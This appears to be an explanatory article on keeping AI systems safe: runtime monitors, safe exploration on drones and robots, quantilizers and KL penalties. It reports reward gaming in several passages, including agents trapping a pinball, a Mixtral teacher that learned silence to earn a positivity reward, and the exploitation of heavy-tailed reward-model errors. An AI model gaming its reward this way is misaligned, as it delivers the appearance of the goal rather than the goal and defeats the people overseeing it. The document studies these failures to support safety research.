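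In the scenario with one aircraft, the learned rule nearly doubled the use of the unverified controller, so the conventional rule was evidently blocking a lot of safe flying. The learned rule also took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 190 for the conventional rule. At 100 m/s, an aircraft travels 19 m in 190 milliseconds, so a faster monitor can by itself justify a smaller margin.

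Neither rule caused a collision in these runs, but 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent, which would be far too high for an aircraft. The proof doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it covers the best possible rule and training may find a worse one. Training clearly found a worse rule in two of the five scenarios, where the conventional rule allowed more freedom without a collision. Miller and colleagues also discarded the networks that were unsafe in evaluation before choosing the best of the rest.

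Time in control is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Under the learned rule, the single aircraft stayed closer to its leader, as intended, but the vehicle on curves stayed farther away, even though its unverified controller was in charge more than seven times as often. The unverified controllers were also ordinary feedback formulas that couldn't have invented a new tactic, so the experiment measured how much room a monitor leaves for novelty but not how an inventive AI would use it.

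### Learning with a monitor present

A monitor can also change what an AI learns. If it rescues the AI from every dangerous dive, the AI never crashes and may not learn to avoid crashing. In 2022 Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues published an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They trained agents with and without various monitors, then tested them with the monitor switched off. Some agents trained with a monitor had come to depend on it. A well-designed reward generally mattered more to successful training than the monitor's protection.

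This dependence is harmless if the monitor always stays on, but dangerous if somebody removes the monitor because the AI has never crashed. That record reflects both the AI and the monitor. An agent that needed rescuing 50 times and one that never needed rescuing may both finish training without a crash, so the number of interventions is a better guide to what the agent has learned than the crash record.

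Designers can penalize the AI whenever the monitor steps in. This discourages dependence on the monitor, but it also teaches the AI to stay well away from the boundary, which adds a hidden margin to the one the engineers chose. Könighofer and colleagues describe another approach, in which the system records each unsafe situation and replays it to the AI to speed up learning. They also report that enforcing safety during training can improve performance when following the safety rule also helps with the task. For example, avoiding the ground helps a pilot win, so a monitor that prevents crashes may keep an AI from wasting time on hopeless tactics. A 500-foot rule makes winning harder, at least for a pilot that fights as Falco did.

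### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending guarantees of this kind to AI in general. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the example of the descending aircraft, the world model contains the reaction time and braking rate, the specification is that the aircraft must stay above the floor, and the calculation of 300 m is the proof.

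Besides its appeal for safety, the proposal leaves room for novelty, because a proof doesn't depend on whether a plan looks familiar. An AI could use a strategy as strange as Move 37 if the verifier could show that its effects were acceptable.

Critics object that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the aircraft can really brake at only 20 m/s², the calculation of 300 m is still mathematically correct, but the aircraft will cross the floor while descending at about 45 m/s. A specification can also leave out a necessary limit, as the fusion controller's did with the strain from its coils. Both problems get much harder outside engineering. Physicists can measure how an aircraft brakes, but nobody has an equation for how a city will respond to an AI's advice or a precise definition of harm to its residents.

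One reply is that the world model can give the braking as a range, 20 to 25 m/s², instead of an exact value, and the proof can cover the whole range. This works if the true value is in the range, but it raises the required height to 350 m. The less anyone knows about the world, the wider the ranges have to be and the more good plans the verifier will reject for lack of proof.

Another reply is to keep checking the world model while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that restricts an AI to provably safe actions as long as the environment matches the model used in the proof. When the environment stops matching, the AI may choose other actions, and training encourages it to return to conditions the model covers. This makes harm less likely but doesn't guarantee safety, which is probably the most anyone can expect once the proof's assumptions have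 failed.

Supporters can also start with narrower systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a plan for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. They doubt that engineers can formally verify such a network directly. In their design, the network interprets sensor data and suggests plans, and other software independently checks its output wherever engineers can state precisely what counts as correct. A Simplex layer with a verified backup controller protects the system while it runs.

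This is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues say its unsolved problems include writing the specifications and building faithful world models. The verifier may be the easiest of the three components to improve, because AI has quickly learned to write proofs that Lean accepts. But a faster verifier would not catch a mistaken specification. Aletheia gave correct answers to misread versions of Erdős problems, and a verifier would have approved them.

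The infrared intercepts of 2026 show why the world model is difficult. A monitor can take the other aircraft's position as given when it comes over a data link, but when it comes from a sensor, the monitor has to allow for the sensor misplacing the target or missing it. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" in such cases instead of passing on a guess as fact. That would prevent some accidents, but a plan that relied on an object or effect missing from the world model would also come back as unknown. The monitor would then have to block the plan or refer it to a person, even if it was the best one available.

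## A quadrotor that widens its safe range by measurement

Engineers can shrink a safety margin by measuring the quantities behind it, but taking the measurements can be dangerous. Tuning a drone's controller, for example, requires flying the drone with untried settings, and a bad setting can crash it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced an algorithm for such problems, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and tries a new one only when the data so far imply that the new one is also safe.

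This works only if similar settings give similar results. Suppose performance at some setting is at least 0.8, anything below 0.5 is unsafe, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the setting. Then every setting within 0.15 of that one is safe, because performance can drop by at most 0.3 over that distance. Mathematicians call this limit on the rate of change a Lipschitz constant.

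A trial at the edge of this range can extend it. If performance there is 0.9, every setting within a further 0.2 is safe, but if it is 0.52, the range grows by only 0.01. The range therefore expands quickly where performance is good and almost stops growing near the real boundary.

### Improving the result or enlarging the range

Measurements are noisy, so the 0.8 in this example has to be a cautious estimate instead of a single reading. SafeOpt gets its estimates from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts performance at every setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

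1. It calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound on the performance of each setting.
2. It applies the distance rule to the lower bounds, which gives the set of safe settings.
3. Within that set, it picks out the settings that could turn out to be the best and those that could enlarge the set if they did as well as their upper bounds allow.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and updates the model with the result.

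Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler variant that always tried the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The variant sometimes got stuck because it didn't try mediocre settings just above the safety threshold that would have let it reach a better region. A system that widens its own envelope therefore has to try some settings that probably aren't the best.

In one test, Sui and colleagues used film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* five out of five, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, and the viewer had rated the last of these below the threshold. The unrestricted algorithm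 offered more variety, as the researchers point out, but took more risks to do so.

Another test used data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. SafeOpt explored much of what it could safely reach and rarely chose a bad configuration, while the unrestricted algorithm soon chose one.

### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone (the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0). The algorithm tuned two numbers in the drone's controller, one for how strongly the drone reacted to being in the wrong place and the other for how strongly it reacted to its own speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one meter and settle.

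The team changed the safety rule to avoid having to tune a Lipschitz constant as well. They counted a setting as safe if the model's prediction minus two standard deviations was above the threshold. This moved the smoothness assumption into the Gaussian process, where they had to specify how quickly performance could vary. They assumed that changing either number in a setting by 0.05 to 0.1 could affect performance a lot.

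They also had to set the threshold slightly below the starting controller's performance. If the two had been equal, there would have been no margin for proving any neighboring setting safe, and the search could never have left its starting point.

Some of the 10,000 possible combinations were certain to crash the drone. SafeOpt needed 30 trials and never tried an unsafe combination. The first few trials were very close to the starting point, later ones were farther apart, and the last ones clustered around the best setting. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly, while the final one moved the drone quickly and smoothly. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary optimizer of the same type would have begun with the setting whose performance was most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable.

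### A crash that the safety rule allowed

The same team reported further flights in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). They tuned a more sophisticated controller and defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its intended path. That measure favors reaching the new position as fast as possible, so the algorithm moved toward increasingly aggressive settings. These also amplified the noise in the drone's measurements, and the team stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

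As with the fusion controller that strained its coils, the setup initially lacked a limit it needed. A drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly, so the team limited its rotation to 0.5 radians per second. The maneuver is difficult to fly below about 0.4 radians per second, so the new limit left little room. SafeOpt then stayed within both limits and still found an improvement by increasing the damping, which suppresses oscillation and made a slightly faster response safe.

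The team also used measurements at one speed to extend the range to higher speeds. They first tuned the drone to fly a circle of one-meter radius at 1 meter per second. They then added speed to the model, so that results at a low speed could inform predictions at a slightly higher one. They raised the speed in steps to 1.8 meters per second without breaking a limit. Beyond that, the drone would have strayed too far from the circle.

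At 1 meter per second the drone could follow the circle aggressively, but at higher speeds this became unsafe and gentler settings worked better. A setting that is safe under one condition may be unsafe under another, so the envelope has to include the conditions as well as the settings.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If performance in the first example could change by 4 per unit rather than the assumed 2, a setting 0.15 away might score only 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. Assuming 4 when the truth is 2 is safe but slow, because each trial then proves safety only within 0.075, half the distance. This reduces the area each trial covers to a quarter when there are two numbers to tune, and the volume to about a thousandth when there are ten.

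The drone experiments instead used two standard deviations. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out that SafeOpt's proof requires a factor calculated from the problem. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced it with a rule of thumb, usually 2, which removes the guarantee. In their simulations, such rules of thumb led to significant errors in the bounds even on fairly easy problems.

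The 2016 study acknowledges that a constant factor roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial but not over the whole run. If the model's uncertainties are right, performance falls more than two standard deviations below the prediction about 2.3 percent of the time. In 30 independent trials exactly at the limit of what the rule allows, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50 percent (1 − 0.977³⁰). The actual risk to the drone was probably much lower, since many of its trials were near the best setting, well above the threshold.

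Using the correct factor restores the proof, but the factor depends on a number that measures how complicated the unknown performance function is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently can't reliably bound this number from what they know about a machine. Their algorithm, LoSBO, goes back to the Lipschitz constant and adds a limit on measurement noise. If a reading of 0.8 can be wrong by at most 0.05, the true value is at least 0.75 and the safe distance falls from 0.15 to 0.125. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which settings to try, but the model's errors can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe.

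So the constant that the drone team dropped as a nuisance is the easier assumption to defend, because engineers can sometimes work it out from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the complexity number from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

### Crossing a gap

Even with correct assumptions, SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can safely reach. With a single number to tune, it can't get past an unsafe value, because the distance rule covers a setting only if everything between it and the last trial is safe too. With two or more numbers, it may be able to go around the unsafe settings. If it can't, it won't find a better region on the other side, however long it searches.

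*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can cross some of these gaps. SafeOpt checks the result after each trial, but a robot usually takes a moment to fail, so a computer can watch it and step in. GoSafe first runs SafeOpt, then starts the robot from many positions to learn where its known safe controllers can still recover. After that, it tries settings far from the safe range and switches to a safe controller whenever the robot gets close to a position from which recovery is uncertain. This works like the backup controllers for aircraft, except that GoSafe learns by experiment when to use them.

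The team tested GoSafe on a pendulum whose pole had to stay balanced on a rotating arm. GoSafe used 20 trials for the ordinary SafeOpt search and 100 to learn where it could recover. In the global search that followed, the safe controller had to interrupt most trials, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better setting. The pole never dropped. Another method, which only discouraged failures, found a similar setting after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

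For this pendulum the rival was arguably the better choice, since a dropped pole did little harm and the extra trials brought only a slight improvement. On a fragile robot, those failures could cause severe damage, as Baumann and colleagues point out. GoSafe will also interrupt the best setting every time if that setting takes the robot through positions from which no known controller can recover. But it keeps a list of the trials it stopped and may return to them once it has learned to recover from more positions. A successor, GoSafeOpt, is meant to make the approach work for larger systems.

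### Learning on a real race car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that trains a neural network, a much larger task than tuning two numbers. It needs a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or old data, and a limit on how much unsafe behavior a run may contain.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 points and the run has used 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the new policy can go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, so the new policy can stay in control for longer.

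SOOPER does most of its experimenting inside a model of the world that it learns from real runs. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of what the cautious one would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only where it can safely do better. This is gentler than a fixed penalty for every takeover. SOOPER also gives a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, so it improves its driving and enlarges its safe range at the same time.

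The team tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER did the rest of its learning on the real car. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn safely on real hardware, but the guarantee only limits the expected total cost of a run, so an occasional run can go badly as long as the average stays within the budget. That may be acceptable for a toy car that touches a tire, but not for a real car that could hit a pedestrian. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees about particular situations and learning in a single continuous run without resets as open problems. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe.

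*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method that stays within its safety limits with high probability throughout training. After training in simulation, its controllers ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without a collision. These machines are more complicated than the race car, but the result provides less evidence about safe exploration because the trial and error took place in simulation.

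### Google's data centers

Google has used a similar approach in its data centers, where cooling takes a lot of electricity and a mistake could overheat the computers. In 2016 DeepMind announced that an AI system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. That system recommended changes, and people decided whether to make them. In 2018 Google and DeepMind described a successor that controlled the cooling directly.

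Every five minutes, the newer system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within limits set by the operators. It discarded any action whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. The data center's own control software then checked the chosen actions against the same limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

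DeepMind at first restricted the system to a narrow operating range and acknowledged that this gave up some savings. The savings still grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months, which DeepMind attributed to the growing amount of data. A system can therefore gain a great deal by learning inside a fixed envelope. DeepMind planned to widen the limits later, but unlike SafeOpt, its system left that decision to people.

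Reinforcement learning has since controlled the cooling of other buildings. In 2022, Luo and others reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites. The buildings and the controllers it replaced were different, so these figures don't show that the newer method was worse.

### A gait hidden by a cut-off

Many robot experiments still use a fixed envelope. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents improve the policies of real robots, which may move only within a region that people consider large enough for the task. If a robot leaves the region, the trial counts as a failure and the robot resets automatically. This protects the equipment, but it also rejects any solution that passes outside the region.

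A simulated humanoid shows what such a rule can hide. Researchers who train one to walk usually end the trial when its torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this cutoff, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground, the thrashing lowers its total reward, and the training algorithm may not reinforce the good steps at the start.

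Batra and colleagues removed the cut-off while testing the method from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which collects many different ways of moving instead of only the fastest. They sorted these movements by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value of zero was impossible. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. An earlier algorithm had similarly found that a six-legged robot could move without using its feet by flipping onto its back.

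The humanoid had to fall before it could slide on its hips, and the cut-off ended every trial when it fell. Training couldn't reach the sliding gait across this gap, just as SafeOpt can't reach some better settings. But a fall in simulation harms nothing, so the gap existed only because of the cut-off, which was meant to make training more efficient.

Whether the gait counts as beneficial novelty depends on what the robot is for. It is useless for climbing stairs and might damage a real robot's hips, but it could help a robot with a broken foot get back to its charger. The cut-off rejected the gait based only on height. Researchers can easily find out what such a rule excludes by switching it off in some simulated runs and watching what the robot does. They can keep the cut-off on the real machine, where a fall may break something, unless a new gait looks useful enough to justify testing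 it.

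## Quantilizers and KL penalties, which keep an AI close to trusted behavior

SafeOpt could measure how far a new drone setting was from a tested one because settings are numbers. Sentences and business plans have no such scale, so designers can instead use how often an action would occur under the reference policy, such as the behavior of a careful person. An action the person takes every day counts as close, while one they would take once in 10,000 decisions counts as far away.

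### Choosing at random from the top fraction

An optimizer takes whichever action has the highest estimated value, so one badly overestimated action can decide what it does. In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions that the reference policy might take by their estimated value.
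2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until they make up a fraction q of the reference policy's choices.
3. It picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

With q at 0.1, a quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. With q at 1 it copies the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another fatal illness more common. That plan might score well on a carelessly written goal, but human researchers would almost never propose it, so a quantilizer based on their choices is unlikely to pick it.

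The safety guarantee takes little algebra. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to bring the total to 1, and gives every other action zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only the share that is left.) The new probability Q(a) therefore never exceeds D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, then

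Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what the reference policy causes. If a careful employee's decisions do $10 of damage on average, a quantilizer that draws on them with q = 0.1 does at most $100 on average. This holds even if the value estimates are badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any of the apples. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher estimated value while keeping every action within the same 1/q limit.

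### What the bound assumes

The algebra works only if h(a) is never negative, meaning the actions have no large hidden benefits. Suppose some of the employee's unusual decisions quietly save the company $1 million and an equal number quietly lose it $1 million. The average damage is zero, so the reference policy looks harmless. If the losing decisions have higher estimated values, the quantilizer keeps those and drops the others. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden gains don't, either imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

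The bound also applies only to a single choice. If an AI quantilizes ten successive decisions with q at 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as it is under the trusted behavior. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires estimating how likely a person is to carry out each plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions under an extra assumption about how harms arise. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

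Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make any new AI it builds a quantilizer too. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to an optimizer if doing so would be bizarre under the reference policy. That answer was reasonable in 2015 but is weaker now, because people routinely pass tasks to AI agents and a reference policy based on their behavior would include delegation as a normal step.

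Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. One goal rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, and an optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it fall over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers so that it kept scoring indefinitely. Carey had classed this strategy as unwanted, though another designer might have welcomed it.

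The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and they beat the optimizers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 was much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Small samples may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

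### A rare move and a rare disaster

Google estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. A quantilizer based on human play with q at 0.01 would choose such a move at most 1 percent of the time, even if it ranked the move first. The move becomes certain only when q falls to 0.0001, which loosens the harm bound to 10,000 times the reference policy's harm. A bound that loose is harmless in Go, but it could be intolerable for an AI that runs a hospital's drug orders.

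A 1 percent chance may still be enough where the AI can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of making the move at least once is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A quantilizer could therefore propose unusual programs to a checker like FunSearch's and lose little. When the AI gets only one attempt and has to act on it, it will miss the move 99 times in 100 at the same setting.

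Lowering q can make harmful actions more likely, just as it can beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post about Taylor's proposal, recommends quantilizing if some fairly common actions do substantially better than average. If people almost never have the best ideas, the harm bound grows faster than the benefit as q falls, and imitation is safer.

### KL divergence in language-model training

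Developers of language models widely use a related limit. They train a base model to predict text, then collect people's judgments of its replies and train a *reward model* to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's replies score higher. The reward model is always somewhat wrong, so to limit the damage, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's behavior moves away from the base model's.

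The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P is the new policy and D the reference policy, then

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model's replies to the kinds that the reward model scores accurately.

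A policy that always plays the 1-in-10,000 move has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, from the trusted policy, and so does a policy that always takes an equally rare catastrophic action. Only the reward can distinguish the two, but developers added the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward.

KL also limits an average rather than each action. A quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its reference policy, so the two kinds of limit can be compared at the same distance. The table gives the highest probability that each allows for the 1-in-10,000 move and for a rarer disaster that the reference policy would cause once in a million decisions.

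| Limit | Rare move, at most | Rarer disaster, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| KL limit of 4.6 nats | 57% | 38% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | 100% | 1% |
| KL limit of 9.2 nats | 100% | 71% |

A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows the unusual move far more often than the quantilizer does, but it also allows the disaster 3,800 times as often. These are worst cases, in which the reward strongly favors the action. A reward model that gave the disaster a low score would keep it rare under either limit.

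Usefully for safety, a finite limit on KL divergence forbids any action to which the reference policy gives a probability of exactly zero, because a policy that ever takes such an action has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Some other distance measures don't guarantee this. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, so a limit of 0.1 would let an AI, 10 percent of the time, take an action that the trusted person would never take.

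### When the reference policy is an imitation

The base model is only an imitation of the people whose text it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this can make a limit on KL divergence from the base model ineffective. Suppose a careful teacher would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 because it had too little data to rule the action out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the teacher.

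Their main theorem shows how badly this can fail in situations that have never occurred before. An ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person well so far and have short descriptions. Every sensible hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will do whatever earns the AI the most reward. The event hasn't happened yet, so no data can distinguish the two. The twin gets less weight only because its description is longer.

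Each extra bit of description halves the twin's weight. If the addition took 20 bits, which is unrealistically short, the twins would keep about a millionth of the total weight (2⁻²⁰). The AI could wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward from then on, and its total KL divergence would be at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it kept acting.

More demonstrations barely help. As they accumulate, the events that remain unprecedented become more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that ordinary training would find it.

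### Twenty nats of silence

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model from 2023, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. One copy of Mixtral played the student. A second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher and received a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The usual KL penalty was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a good strategy or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each conversation and built its policy so that it could not exceed that budget.

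With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once the transcript was full of empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

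A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something the base model would do in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations consists of repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and with 20 nats they made it more common. The same total spread over a longer conversation gives a lower average KL per word, so developers who watch only that average could miss the change.

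GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. This is good evidence that a modest KL budget allows an agent to adopt a simple, unhelpful habit. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns. Giving empty replies zero reward would also have removed this particular loophole.

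### Asking for help when uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a driver will brake with 90 percent probability and swerve with 10 percent, while another predicts 70 and 30 percent. The imitator then brakes with 70 percent probability, swerves with 10 percent, and asks the driver what to do with the remaining 20 percent. In an unprecedented situation where one hypothesis predicts only braking and the other only swerving, both actions get zero probability, so the imitator always asks.

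As long as the true description of the driver is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the driver would. A KL limit based on the imitator is then at least as strict as one based on the driver. It rules out anything the driver would never do, which repairs the flaw in the theorem. Requests for help also become rarer over time, according to an earlier proof.

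Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to consider every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The models could all make the same mistake, and then none of them would flag it.

The proposal also limits novelty. If even one plausible hypothesis assigns an unusual action zero probability, the AI can't take it on its own. If the AI asks for help, the person who answers chooses the action and may never have thought of the AI's idea. The AI could play a version of Move 37 only if every plausible model of the human player gave the move some probability and the move fit within the budget. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could hold back a superhuman system, though they still expect "decently-superhuman performance".

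### Rare replies with enormous errors

Even with a perfect reference policy, an AI can exploit some errors in the reward model with very little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true value of a reply plus an error, and ask how common extreme errors are. The chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows if the error is *light-tailed*, and more slowly if it is *heavy-tailed*, as financial returns are.

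Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed. A policy behaves like the base model except that it sometimes produces a reply with a huge error:

| Error in those replies | How often | Gain in average reward | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

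With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with almost no KL divergence by making the bad replies rarer and more extreme. Its average reward is high, but 99,999 of every 100,000 replies are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. They prove that it can happen under any KL limit above zero if the error is heavy-tailed. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, weakening the penalty improves the true value.

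They then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and they searched for extreme inputs but found none worth exploiting. Using the best input 1 percent of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, but it suggests that this failure was not pressing for such models.

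The assumption that errors are unrelated to true value is harder to defend. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they cite other experiments in which too much optimization still made replies worse. They suspect that replies with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward. But a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would then get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, and for a good idea as for an extraordinary one.

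### Limiting where actions lead

Small changes in each action can also add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained an AI to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The AI learned to give slightly less insulin each time than the trusted reference policy, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

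Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster for rare actions. Always taking a 1-in-10,000 action gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, and always taking a 1-in-a-million action gives 13.8, only 50% more. The square root of the chi-squared divergence, which they use as the penalty, rises tenfold, from about 100 to 1,000.

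This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one under the reference policy. Measured in standard deviations, the true improvement is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in the flawed reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r at 0.8, a policy that always took the 1-in-10,000 action would have to raise the flawed reward by 60 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain in the true reward. The formula can therefore certify modest improvements on familiar behavior, but it can almost never certify a move as unusual as Move 37.

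In experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an AI directly on the true reward, which designers normally can't do. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the available improvement over the reference policy each penalty kept:

| Task | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 70% | 84% |
| Insulin dosing | −3% | 86% |
| Pandemic restrictions | 1% | 11% |

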